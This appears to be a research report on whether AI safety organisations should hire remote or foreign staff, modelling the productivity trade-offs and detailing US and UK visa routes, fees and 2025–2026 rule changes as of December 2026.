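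Suppose the local candidate would produce *L*, and the remote candidate would produce *R* if they worked in the office. If remote work reduces output by a fraction *d*, the remote candidate will actually produce *R*(1 − *d*). The two candidates are equally good hires when

*R*(1 − *d*) = *L*, or *R*/*L* = 1/(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 10%, the remote candidate must be about 11% more productive than the local one (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). If *d* is 30%, they must be about 43% more productive.

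For a junior hire, *d* may grow over time. Suppose someone would improve by 15% a year in the office but only 10% a year at home. At home, they would start with no disadvantage, but after three years they would produce about 12% less than they would have in the office. An employer that considers only the first few months could therefore underestimate how much output it loses by hiring junior staff remotely.

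#### Effects on colleagues

A remote hire can also affect people who come to the office. At the retailer, if one member of a team could not attend a meeting in person, everyone usually joined by video. Emanuel and colleagues found that teammates in the same building gave each other 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate worked in another building. Having a teammate a ten-minute walk away reduced feedback as much as having one several states away.

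Split teams may be unusual in other ways, which could explain some of this difference. The researchers therefore looked at teams that split because a new hire could not get a desk nearby. Feedback between the original members fell in these teams, but not in teams where the new hire sat with the others. Only 16 teams split in this way, so the estimate is imprecise.

If the remote hire costs colleagues an amount of output equal to a fraction *e* of what the local candidate would produce, the break-even becomes

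*R*/*L* = (1 + *e*)/(1 − *d*).

If the team's four other members are each as productive as the local candidate, and each loses 2% of their output, then *e* is 8% and the remote candidate has to be considerably better.

| Output lost through remote work (*d*) | Advantage needed if colleagues are unaffected | Advantage needed if *e* is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
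| 20% | 25% | 35% |
| 30% | 43% | 54% |

The value of *e* could also be negative for a while, because senior engineers wrote more code when they were not near their teammates. A team working apart would then produce more at first, but its junior members would learn less.

The first remote member of a team probably does the most harm, because a team that already meets by video loses less when a second joins. Any team that Apollo Research splits between London and San Francisco already has to meet by video, as does a hybrid team whose members come in on different days. Hiring someone in another city may do these teams very little further harm.

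#### How likely is a better candidate?

The employer has to compare the advantage needed with how much better the best remote candidate is likely to be, which depends on how many more people the employer can consider by hiring remotely.

Suppose 20 local people and 100 people elsewhere apply, and the two groups have the same average ability and the same spread. Suppose one standard deviation of ability is worth 40% of an average candidate's output, and the employer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability. The top local scorer would then be expected to produce 37% more than the average candidate, and the top scorer from elsewhere 50% more. The remote candidate would therefore produce about 9% more than the local one, slightly less than the 11% needed if *d* is 10%.

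Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the decision. If the correlation were 0.7, the remote candidate would be about 12% better, which is just enough. With 500 remote applicants and the original correlation of 0.5, the remote candidate would be about 17% better, which is enough if colleagues are unaffected but not if *e* is 8%.

These are averages, and in some hiring rounds the best remote candidate will be far ahead. An employer can allow for this by letting everyone apply, reducing each remote candidate's expected output by the estimated loss from working remotely, and hiring whoever ranks highest. The employer will sometimes misjudge this loss, but a rule that excludes all remote candidates would reject even someone good enough to make up for it. Such a rule makes more sense if assessing the extra applicants would take too much time, or if the work can't leave the office for security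 reasons.

If no suitable local candidate exists, the alternative to a remote hire is an empty post. Someone who loses 30% of their output by working at home may then still be well worth employing, as long as their remaining output justifies the salary and exceeds any output their colleagues lose, including through extra supervision.

### Groupthink

Concentrating a field in a few cities may also make its members think alike. People who share offices, friends and sometimes homes hear the same arguments repeatedly and may hesitate to challenge a view that everyone around them holds. In AI safety, a shared mistake could last for years because researchers can't yet check many of their predictions.

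A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose *n* researchers each estimate a risk, their errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *c*. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

fully independent estimates. For 100 researchers with a correlation of 0.2, this is only 4.8. Doubling the group to 200 raises it to just 4.9, because the new people mostly repeat the errors of the existing ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 without adding anyone would raise it to 9.2.

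An organisation can therefore learn more from a few people who make different mistakes than from many who make the same ones. The break-even calculation would leave out this benefit because it counts only what one person produces alone. A remote researcher who is slightly less productive than the local candidate might still be more useful if they notice an error that the rest of the team shares.

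But living in the same city may not cause much of the correlation, since AI safety researchers in different countries read many of the same papers and online discussions. Offices can also expose people to more opinions. At the retailer, engineers who sat with their teams asked a wider range of colleagues for feedback than those who didn't. Lin and colleagues found more breakthroughs among teams in one place, which would be surprising if working together usually made people conform. Still, each team could be original while researchers across a city shared the same assumptions about which problems matter.

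Remote hiring would reduce groupthink only if it brought in people with different views. A researcher in Nairobi who was hired through the same fellowship and referees as an employer's Berkeley staff may have learned to think about AI in much the same way. An experienced public health official who already lives in Berkeley might disagree with the team more often.

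## What stops a US organisation from hiring someone abroad?

A US employer needs the government's permission to employ a foreign researcher in its office, and how hard that is to get depends largely on the kind of employer. A nonprofit research organisation can apply for an H-1B work visa at any time of year, but a company has to enter a lottery in March, and a winning candidate can't start until October. Other visas have no lottery, but each is open only to certain people, such as researchers with outstanding records or citizens of particular countries. The government changed the rules repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and several changes were still pending in early December 2026.

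### How a company gets an H-1B

The H-1B visa covers jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. The employer applies for it and must pay at least the prevailing wage. The Department of Labor sets this minimum for each occupation and area. A worker can usually hold the visa for up to six years.

Congress limits new H-1B visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Up to 6,800 of the 65,000 go to citizens of Chile and Singapore under trade agreements, according to New Kerala's *FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap Reached; Filing for Selected Applicants Opens*. Nearly all companies are "cap-subject", meaning their petitions count towards these limits.

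The company first registers its candidate with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides H-1B petitions. In the most recent round, employers could register people between 4 and 19 March 2026 for $215 each, according to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026). USCIS then held the lottery and notified the winning employers by the end of March. They had 90 days from 1 April to file a full petition, and The National Law Review reported that new staff could not start before 1 October.

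A company that met an ideal candidate in April 2026 had to wait until March 2027 to register them for the H-1B lottery, and the candidate could not start until October 2027, eighteen months after they met. USCIS sometimes holds a second lottery if places are left over, but *H-1B FY2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agency had filled all 85,000 places by July and ruled out a second lottery.

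Winning the lottery only lets the employer file a petition, which USCIS can still refuse. If USCIS approves it, a candidate living abroad must then get a visa from a US consulate. Financial Express' *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27* mentions delays in getting interviews at the consulates in India.

#### The lottery now favours higher pay

Until 2026, everyone in the H-1B visa lottery had the same chance, apart from a second draw for people with advanced US degrees. The Department of Homeland Security's rule *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) changed the lottery to favour higher salaries. The government divides salaries for each occupation and area into four levels, and a candidate now gets one entry at the lowest level, two at the second, three at the third and four at the highest.

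If one entry has a probability *p* of being drawn, a candidate with *k* entries has roughly a

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of winning. If *p* is 20%, the chances at the four levels are 20%, 36%, 49% and 59%. Four entries are worth less than four times as much as one because a candidate can win only once.

A 20% chance of selection in the H-1B lottery is plausible for someone without a US degree. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the 2027 fiscal year, down 38.5% from the year before, according to Business Standard's *H-1B registrations down; more approvals for higher degrees, salaries*. With 65,000 places in the general draw, the average chance would be about 31%, or somewhat higher because USCIS selects extra people to allow for petitions that fail. *USCIS Completes FY 2027 H-1B Initial Selection* (2026), a lawyer's blog post written before USCIS released any figures, estimated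 10–15% at the lowest wage level and 70–80% at the highest. Those estimates can't both be right, because the four entries given at the highest level can't make selection more than four times as likely as the single entry given at the lowest.

In the published results, only 17.7% of the people selected were at the lowest wage level, and 71.5% had a master's degree or higher from a US university, up from 57% the year before. AI companies pay some of the highest salaries in their area, so their researchers will often get three or four entries, while a recent graduate or a junior operations hire may get only one or two.

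The salaries needed for each level may soon rise. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal that would raise the threshold for the lowest level from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local wages for the occupation, and for the highest from the 67th to the 88th. Someone paid at the 75th percentile would drop from four lottery entries to three. The lowest level is also the legal minimum, so some junior staff would need a raise to qualify. The White House was reviewing a final version in November, and Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* reported that it could apply to the March 2027 lottery.

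### Why some nonprofits can skip the lottery

Universities, government research organisations and nonprofit research organisations are cap-exempt, which means their H-1B petitions don't count towards the annual limit. They can file a petition in any month, and the person they hire can start as soon as the petition is approved and the person has a visa.

To qualify as a nonprofit research organisation, an employer must show that it is a nonprofit and that research is a "fundamental activity". DHS (2024) introduced this test in a rule that took effect in January 2025. According to the immigration law firm Shusterman, the employer previously had to be "primarily engaged" in research or have research as its primary mission. Research no longer has to be the employer's main activity, so a nonprofit that also trains people or advises governments should find it easier to qualify.

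METR and Redwood Research look like strong candidates, because both are nonprofits that mainly do research. A nonprofit that mostly campaigns or makes grants would have a weaker case, even if it publishes some reports. A fellowship provider such as MATS might qualify because its fellows produce research, though USCIS could regard it as a training organisation. An AI company can't qualify this way, however much safety research it publishes, because it isn't a nonprofit.

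There is a little evidence that AI safety organisations have used the exemption. In forum posts, the engineer Andy Jones said that OpenAI had used it when it was a charity and that Redwood probably had too. METR expects that it can avoid the lottery, which is better evidence, although USCIS still has to accept the claim when METR files a petition.

#### Links with exempt organisations

An employer can also be exempt because of its connection to a university. According to the law firm Duane Morris, a nonprofit must have an active working relationship with the university for research or education, and one of the nonprofit's fundamental activities must be to contribute directly to the university's research or teaching. A small AI safety nonprofit that runs a joint project with a university department might meet this test.

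A company's employee can sometimes be exempt from the H-1B cap. According to Constangy's *DHS issues Final Rule modernizing H-1B program*, the person must spend at least half their time on essential work that advances a fundamental purpose of an exempt organisation. They don't have to work on its premises, because USCIS considers their duties rather than their location. A company could therefore employ a researcher who spends three days a week on a university's safety project, but it would get only the other two days for its own work.

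#### Moving between employers

The exemption applies to the job, so someone who moves from an exempt nonprofit to a company usually has to enter the lottery. A researcher who joined METR from abroad might therefore be unable to accept an offer from an AI company for a year or more. This could help nonprofits keep staff, but it makes their jobs less attractive to people who may later want to move to a company.

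An H-1B worker who changes employer doesn't need to go through the lottery again and can usually start once the new employer has filed its petition, according to the immigration lawyer Poorvi Chothani in Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring*. Foreign engineers already working at American technology companies are therefore much easier to hire than equally good engineers abroad.

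### The dispute over a $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the US unless their employer paid $100,000. A month later, USCIS explained that the fee applied only to new petitions for people outside the country, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. Employers could still hire a foreign student who was already in the US, and they didn't have to pay the fee to do so.

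The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued over the $100,000 H-1B fee, but a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government in December 2025. The judge held that the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners covered the fee. Twenty states then won a separate case in Massachusetts on 8 June 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and that the agencies had skipped the required public consultation. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* reported that the ruling applied to the whole country, not just the states that had sued.

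USCIS could keep collecting the fee for several weeks while the government asked for a hold on the ruling. On 24 July, the appeals court in Boston refused the request, and the government had to stop collecting it, as The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. The court thought the government had not shown that it was likely to win its appeal.

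On 25 August, DHS proposed a different fee in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which would charge $103,265 for every cap-subject petition, on top of existing fees. DHS bases this fee on its power to recover the cost of running the immigration system, so the rulings on the proclamation don't settle whether the new fee is legal. AIP thinks the new fee will probably face court challenges too, because the law has traditionally limited fees to the cost of processing applications.

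On 18 September, Trump extended the original $100,000 requirement until 21 September 2027. The same day, he told agencies to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs when they review its H-1B petitions (Greenberg Traurig, *September 2026 H-1B Changes*, 2026). This could cause problems for a large technology company hiring safety researchers while cutting similar jobs elsewhere.

A second court, in California, blocked the $100,000 fee on 30 September. The judge ordered the agencies to stop enforcing it unless they first went through the proper rulemaking process, according to The National Law Review. The government appealed on 9 October. It also asked the judge to pause the case during the appeal. The hearing on that request is on 14 January 2027, according to National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case*.

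In its 4 December review, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm reported that employers still didn't have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee and that DHS had not finalised the proposed $103,265 fee. According to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*, USCIS had begun approving petitions filed without the payment, but some had waited longer than 15 business days, the response time that employers pay extra for.

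#### Which employers the fees affect

The two fees would affect AI safety nonprofits and companies differently. The $100,000 fee had no general exemption for research nonprofits (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*), but it applied only to people abroad. The proposed fee would exempt those nonprofits, but companies would owe it even for recruits already in the US. If both fees were in force, a company would owe $203,265 for a new recruit from abroad.

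Spread over three years, $103,265 is about $34,400 a year, which is 11% of a $300,000 salary at an AI company and 38% of a $90,000 salary at a campaigning nonprofit that doesn't qualify for the exemption. The AI company might well pay it for someone it badly wanted. The immigration lawyer Bo Cooper told McKenzie that the proposal includes no refund if USCIS refuses the petition, and the employer could also lose its money if the worker soon moved to another job.

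The original fee deterred many employers while it was in force. Only about 85 paid it between September 2025 and February 2026, according to a Center for Immigration Studies count cited by Financial Express. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* reports that US consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Some employers may only have postponed hiring in the hope that the courts would remove the fee.

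### One researcher, two job offers

Suppose a researcher in Bengaluru gets two offers in early December 2026, one from a cap-exempt nonprofit in Berkeley and one from an AI company in San Francisco. The researcher is an Indian citizen with an Indian master's degree and has never held an H-1B. The table assumes that the 2027 lottery follows the same calendar as the last one and that a single entry has a 20% chance of being selected.

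| | Cap-exempt nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| First application | December 2026 | Registration in March 2027 |
| Earliest likely start | About March 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Chance in the lottery | No lottery | 59% at the highest wage level, 20% at the lowest |
| Usual government fees | About $2,000 to $5,000 | About $2,000 to $5,000, plus $215 to register |
| Extra cost if the $100,000 fee returns | $100,000 | $100,000 |
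| Extra cost if the proposed fee becomes final | None | $103,265 |

Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee* gives the usual fees, and the employer would normally have to pay a lawyer as well. The March start is optimistic because the nonprofit first has to file a wage declaration with the Department of Labor, then wait at least a few weeks for USCIS, and the researcher still needs an interview at a consulate. Even if this took until June, the nonprofit would have its researcher four months before the company could.

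If the company loses the lottery in 2027, it can try again in 2028 for a start that October. The chance of losing both times is about 17% at the highest wage level and 64% at the lowest.

The nonprofit's main risk is that the government wins its appeals. USCIS has said that DHS intends to collect the $100,000 if the court order blocking it is lifted, so an employer that files now could still be billed later. An organisation with nine staff may be unwilling to take that risk even if it thinks the government will probably lose.

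While it waits, the company could also hire the researcher in India through an employer of record, or place them in an office in another country if it has one. After a year with a foreign branch of the company, the researcher might be able to transfer to the US on an L-1 visa, which has no lottery. The L-1 is only for managers, executives and people with specialised knowledge of the company, so someone who had learned the company's internal systems would be more likely to qualify than someone with general research skills.

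### Visas that avoid the lottery

#### O-1 visas for outstanding researchers

The O-1 visa is for people with extraordinary ability and has no annual limit or minimum salary. A scientist who hasn't won a major international award must usually meet at least three of eight criteria. These include publishing scholarly articles, reviewing other researchers' work, making original contributions of major significance, and earning a high salary. USCIS then judges whether the person's whole record puts them near the top of their field.

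A researcher who publishes at leading machine learning conferences and reviews papers for them may already meet two of the O-1 criteria. But publications without peer review, such as blog posts, are common in AI safety and may be harder to use as evidence. The O-1 therefore suits established researchers better than career changers or operations staff. An O-1 holder's spouse can't work in the US on a dependant visa, which could be a serious problem for a couple with two careers.

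#### Visas for particular nationalities

Citizens of some countries have much easier routes. Canadians and Mexicans can get TN status for jobs on a list of professions, with no annual limit, and Canadians can apply at the border. The list includes engineers, computer systems analysts and many kinds of scientist. Machine learning researcher is not on the list, so the employer has to show that the job fits a listed profession. Australians can use the E-3, which has its own limit of 10,500 a year, and citizens of Chile and Singapore can use the H-1B1.

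Under these routes, how easily a company can hire someone from abroad depends heavily on their nationality. It could bring in a Canadian engineer within weeks, while an equally good Indian engineer with few publications might have to rely on the lottery.

#### Students already in the US

Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students at US universities work for up to twelve months in a job related to their degree, usually after graduating. Science and engineering graduates can extend this to three years in total. That gives a company up to three chances to win the H-1B lottery while the person is working for it.

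Many students have used a second scheme, Curricular Practical Training, for internships before they graduate. In August 2026, the government said universities could approve an internship under this scheme only if the degree required every student on the course to do one. An AI safety fellowship that a student chooses to join is very unlikely to meet that condition. Forum Together reports that Harvard, MIT and two other large universities paused some approvals in response.

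OPT may also become much less useful. DHS has sent the White House a proposal for a new OPT fee, reportedly about $100,000, though the text is not public. Another rule would have limited most students and exchange visitors to stays of four years at a time, but a court blocked it on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect (Pabian Law, 2026).

#### J-1 exchange visas

The J-1 visa is for people coming to the US temporarily for research, training or other kinds of exchange. Only organisations approved by the State Department can sponsor one. Many universities are approved, and a small nonprofit can often use an outside agency that sponsors interns and trainees for other organisations.

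The J-1 visa has categories for people at different career stages. Interns must be students at a foreign university or have graduated within the past year. Trainees need either a foreign degree and a year of relevant work outside the US, or five years of relevant work. Research scholars can stay for up to five years, and short-term scholars for up to six months.

Some J-1 holders, such as those whose government paid for the visit, must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. A fellow offered a permanent job in Berkeley could then be unable to accept it without a waiver. A fellowship should check whether this condition applies to each person before choosing the J-1.

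#### Green cards

A green card, or permanent residence, lets someone work for almost any employer, but getting one usually takes far too long to be a practical way to hire. The US issues roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' families, and generally limits each country to 7% of them. Indians in the main categories for skilled workers may wait more than a decade.

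Some strong researchers can apply for a green card without an employer, either as people of extraordinary ability or because their work is in the national interest. The country limits still apply, so an Indian researcher could be approved and then spend years in a queue.

These queues also affect people an organisation has already hired. An H-1B worker who is far enough through the green card process can stay beyond the usual six years, but still needs an employer to sponsor them. H-1B workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor. DHS has proposed to remove this period, according to Forum Together, and is considering whether to stop some H-1B workers' spouses from working. Both changes could discourage a parent from moving to Berkeley for a job that depends on a nonprofit's next grant.

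### Which routes suit a three-month fellowship?

Fellowships are usually short and leave only a few months to arrange a visa, which rules out some routes.

| Route | Who can use it | Suits a three-month fellowship? |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B through the lottery | Graduate-level staff at companies | No |
| Cap-exempt H-1B | Graduate-level staff at research nonprofits and universities | Rarely |
| O-1 | Researchers with outstanding records | Sometimes, but few fellows qualify |
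| TN | Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions | Yes, if it is a job in a listed profession |
| OPT | Foreign students and recent graduates of US universities | Yes |
| Curricular Practical Training | Students whose degree requires a placement | Rarely since August 2026 |
| J-1 | Interns, trainees and scholars with an approved sponsor | Yes, if arranged early |
| L-1 | Staff with a year at the company's foreign branch | No |
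| Green card | People who have reached the end of the queue | Yes, for those who already have one |

A cap-exempt H-1B is legally possible for a short job, but the fellowship would have to employ the fellow and pay the prevailing wage. MATS pays $5,000 a month, equivalent to $60,000 a year, which is probably below the prevailing wage for a computer scientist in the Bay Area. The employer would also have to complete nearly the same paperwork as for a three-year stay.

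The J-1 visa is usually the best option for someone living outside the US. A fellowship is much more likely to get fellows in on time if it finds a sponsor before opening applications than if it waits until it has made offers. OPT works well for recent graduates of US universities, but they can spend only 90 days unemployed during the first year, so they need to find their next job quickly after the fellowship.

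Business visitors can attend conferences and meetings, but generally can't do paid work for a US organisation. This makes it risky to do a fellowship on a visitor visa, and may be why METR can't always pay candidates for a work trial.

### Entry bans

Some people can't use these routes because of their nationality. In December 2025, Trump expanded his entry restrictions to cover citizens of 39 countries from the start of 2026. For some countries, including Iran, he barred almost all new visas. For others, including Nigeria, he barred immigrant, visitor, student and exchange visas, but left temporary work visas available.

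A Nigerian researcher could therefore be eligible for an H-1B at a research nonprofit but unable to get a J-1 for a fellowship that would introduce them to such an employer. The nonprofit would have to hire them without first seeing them work in person, which employers that rely on fellowships may be reluctant to do. Dual citizens could generally avoid the restrictions by travelling on a passport from an unaffected country.

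A separate proclamation from 2020 bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from getting student and exchange visas if they have links to institutions that support China's military. AI is one of the fields in which such links are likely to receive attention. AI safety employers say they find it hard to recruit Mandarin speakers, and the proclamation makes it even harder to bring some of those speakers to the US.

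### How many researchers do visa problems deter?

The most relevant survey dates back to 2019, when GovAI researchers and their colleagues surveyed 524 people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The US was the most popular country to move to, followed by the UK, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often based their decisions about moving on professional opportunities, then on lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships.

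Just under half of the AI researchers surveyed said that a country's immigration policies were important to their choice of country, and about a quarter said that current immigration difficulties were a deciding factor. Respondents saw visa problems as a particular obstacle to AI research in the US, the UK and Canada. Some of the quarter who were deterred may still have been able to move, because people can decide against a country to avoid paperwork they would have completed successfully.

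The sample also differs from the people AI safety organisations most often reject. Authors at leading conferences are more likely than recent graduates or career changers to qualify for an O-1, so the survey may understate the difficulties junior candidates face. Respondents answered before the $100,000 fee, the weighted lottery and the recent entry bans, and researchers may find the US less attractive now.

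Newer figures cover much broader groups. The fall in H-1B registrations in 2026 is weak evidence about AI researchers because outsourcing companies were already cutting back before the $100,000 fee. Business Standard reported that petitions from Cognizant and 18 Indian technology services firms fell from 36,453 in 2024 to 8,160 in 2025. The fall in petitions through consulates is better evidence about the fee's effect, but those figures don't separate researchers from other workers.

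There is also some evidence from physics, whose researchers often move into AI research. McKenzie cites an AIP report that a record number of foreign physicists left the US in 2025 after finishing their doctorates there, partly because of worries about science funding and changes to visa policy. Funding cuts are less likely to drive people out of AI safety, where employers have money they can't spend.

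None of these sources counts people who wanted an AI safety job and couldn't get a visa. An employer could partly measure this by recording how many offers fall through for immigration reasons and how many applicants it rejects early because they need sponsorship. Those records would still leave out people who never applied because the job was in Berkeley.

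## How do the UK and other countries compare?

Small AI safety organisations can usually hire from abroad more easily in the UK than in the US. The UK has no visa lottery for skilled workers, approved employers can sponsor people at any time of year, and some candidates can get a visa without an employer. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also have their own nationality and security rules, so a visa isn't enough for every job. Canada and Singapore also admit skilled workers quickly, but they have far fewer AI safety employers.

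### The main UK routes

| Route | Who can use it | Needs an employer? | Length of first visa | Application fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled Worker | People with a suitable job offer from an approved employer | Yes | Up to five years | £819 for up to three years, £1,618 for longer |
| Global Talent | Leading or promising people in research, technology and some other fields | No | Up to five years | £766 |
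| High Potential Individual | Recent graduates of top universities outside the UK | No | Two years, or three with a PhD | £880 |
| Graduate | People in the UK who have just finished a degree there | No | Two years, or three with a PhD | £937 |

The fees come from UK Visas and Immigration's *Home Office immigration and nationality fees, 8 April 2026* (2026). The agency's *UK visa fees* (2014), which it updates with each change, lists a newer table for 8 October, so some amounts may have risen since. Adults on all four routes also pay a health surcharge for access to the National Health Service, usually £1,035 for each year of the visa, according to the government page *How much it costs*.

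#### Skilled Worker

An employer needs a sponsor licence, the Home Office's approval to employ foreign workers. The government's guide to the *Skilled Worker visa* gives a licence fee of £611 for small businesses and charities and £1,682 for larger organisations, and a usual wait of about eight weeks. The employer then issues an electronic record of the job, called a certificate of sponsorship, and the candidate has three months to apply for the visa. The Home Office usually decides applications from abroad within three weeks, so an employer without a licence might need about three months in total.

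The job must pay at least £41,700 or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. Most London salaries that AI safety organisations advertise are above £41,700. For example, GovAI's hiring specialist job starts at £66,000. The going rate can still be a problem for junior technical staff. If an engineer's going rate is £54,000, an offer of £48,000 is too low.

Some people can qualify on a lower salary. New entrants, who include many recent graduates, need at least £33,400 and at least 70% of the going rate. Someone with a PhD relevant to the job can qualify from £37,500, according to *Skilled Worker Visas*, a guide by the immigration law firm IAS, but must also earn a percentage of the going rate.

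The government announced changes to these thresholds in its Budget on 28 October 2026. From spring 2027, it will base going rates on the 25th percentile of pay for each occupation instead of the median, as Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* reports. It will also raise the £41,700 minimum in line with wages. If the engineer's going rate fell to £43,000 and the general minimum rose to £44,000, the £48,000 offer would qualify. But Lee & Thompson's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) notes that lower going rates may make little difference where the general minimum is higher.

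The law firm also expects the government to remove the PhD discounts and set a single £33,400 threshold for new entrants. Withers, another law firm, was less sure in *UK Budget 2026* (2026) that the government would adopt all its advisers' recommendations, and expected new rules before the end of the year. If the government removes the discounts, a small nonprofit offering £39,000 to an experienced researcher with a doctorate could lose the right to sponsor them.

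Applications from abroad for the UK's Skilled Worker visa fell by 42% in the year to October 2026, according to *UK Skilled Worker Visa Applications From Abroad Fall 42%* (2026). Much of the fall may come from jobs quite unlike AI safety research, because in July 2025 the government raised the minimum skill level for most jobs from roughly A-level to graduate level.

#### Global Talent

A Global Talent applicant usually gets an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society, before applying for the visa. The holder can change employers, work for several organisations or do independent research without asking the Home Office. Applications on the standard endorsement route rose from 2,700 in 2020 to 9,400 in 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026). It summarises the *Talent routes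 review* (2026) by the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government on immigration.

The route doesn't require an employer, but applicants still need contacts, because endorsing bodies usually want reference letters. The committee wants referees to send these letters directly to the endorsing body, and wants guidelines that bar referees with a commercial or personal conflict of interest. In a small field such as AI safety, an applicant's best-known referee may also be a collaborator or potential employer. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could therefore leave some applicants without enough suitable referees.

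The committee also recommends an income test for Global Talent visa holders when they apply for settlement, the right to live in the UK permanently. They would need to earn at least as much as a full-time worker on the National Living Wage, the legal minimum wage for adults. Independent safety researchers who live on small or irregular grants could struggle to meet this requirement.

The government is also making the route easier to use. It has said it will reimburse visa fees for people in AI, quantum computing and some other technologies. It has also let more than 100 research-intensive businesses support applicants through a separate "endorsed funder" pathway, and plans to add more from spring 2027. A large AI company seems more likely to be included than a nonprofit with nine staff.

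#### High Potential Individual and Graduate visas

The High Potential Individual visa is for people who graduated within the past five years from a university on the government's list. To be listed, a university must be in the top 100 of at least two of three world rankings, according to ILPA's *Statement of Changes to the Immigration Rules*, a summary by an association of immigration lawyers. The government caps the route at 8,000 applications a year but expected only about 4,000 people to use it, so the cap may not matter much. The government now plans to include the top 150 institutions and raise the cap in proportion.

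This route favours people who could afford, or won funding for, a famous university. No Indian university has been on the list, so a researcher in Bengaluru with an Indian master's degree can't use the route, however good their work is. A less able graduate of a listed American university can move to London without a job offer and look for one there.

The Graduate visa is for people already in the UK who have just finished a degree there. Those who apply by 31 December 2026 get two years, or three with a PhD. Most who apply from 1 January 2027 will get only 18 months, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The Budget partly reversed this cut, promising two years to graduates of universities that comply well with immigration rules and have good graduate employment outcomes.

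The High Potential Individual and Graduate visas give an employer time to see someone's work before deciding whether to sponsor them. Holders can't extend either visa, so anyone who wants to stay must switch to another route. A year-long fellowship could use up most of an 18-month visa, leaving the fellow only a few months to find an employer willing to sponsor them.

A fellowship can also bring someone to the UK on a Government Authorised Exchange visa, through an organisation approved to run an exchange scheme. The application costs £340 and the certificate of sponsorship £55, and people who come for six months or less don't pay the health surcharge. As with the American J-1 visa, a small fellowship needs to find a scheme before it makes offers.

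### What a three-year hire costs

Suppose a London charity with nine staff wants to hire a researcher from abroad for three years. It has never sponsored anyone. The table compares a candidate who needs a Skilled Worker visa with one who already holds a three-year Global Talent visa.

| Charge | Who pays | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor licence | Employer | £611 | £0 |
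| Certificate of sponsorship | Employer | £525 | £0 |
| Immigration Skills Charge | Employer | £1,440 | £0 |
| Visa application and endorsement | Candidate, unless the employer offers | £819 | £766, already paid |
| Health surcharge | Candidate, unless the employer offers | £3,105 | £3,105, already paid |
| **Employer's total** | | **£2,576** | **£0** |
| **Candidate's total** | | **£3,924** | **£3,871** |

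The skills charge is a levy on employers that sponsor foreign workers. Small and charitable sponsors used to pay £364 for the first year, according to IAS's *Work Visa UK*. The government raised the charge by 32% in December 2025, to about £480 a year, or £1,440 over three years. The charge, the certificate fee and the health surcharge did not change in April 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

Employers don't have to pay the skills charge for some research occupations. If the charity's job fits one of them, its total falls to £1,136. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a software engineer at the same charity, even one working on the same project.

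The charity can't lawfully recover the licence fee, certificate fee or skills charge from the researcher, according to *Skilled Worker Visa Fees & Sponsor Costs 2026*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris. The researcher is responsible for the visa fee and health surcharge, but many employers offer to pay them. If the charity did so, it would spend £6,500, or about 3.6% of a £60,000 salary over the three years.

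Bringing a family costs much more. A partner pays the same £3,924 as the researcher, and a child pays £819 plus a reduced surcharge of £776 a year. Applicants pay the surcharge for the whole visa in advance, so a couple with one child would need almost £11,000 before leaving home. The Migration Advisory Committee accepted that these upfront costs worry families, but didn't find enough evidence to recommend wider fee cuts.

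The £6,500 total is more than the $2,000 to $5,000 in government fees that a research nonprofit usually pays for an H-1B. According to the Migration Observatory, a research group at Oxford University, the UK's fees are high partly because the Home Office has been able to use them since 2004 to subsidise the rest of the immigration system. So a nonprofit that can skip the H-1B lottery doesn't save money on official fees by hiring in London. But the UK's rules are more predictable, and an AI company in London avoids the lottery.

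The official charges also leave out staff time. Someone at the charity has to prepare the licence application, keep records on the researcher and tell the Home Office about changes such as a long absence or a new job. A second sponsored hire is easier, because the charity already has a licence and knows what to do. The charity's own charges for that hire would be £1,965. The Global Talent holder can start as soon as they have served their notice, and the charity only has to check their right to work.

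### How long people must wait for settlement

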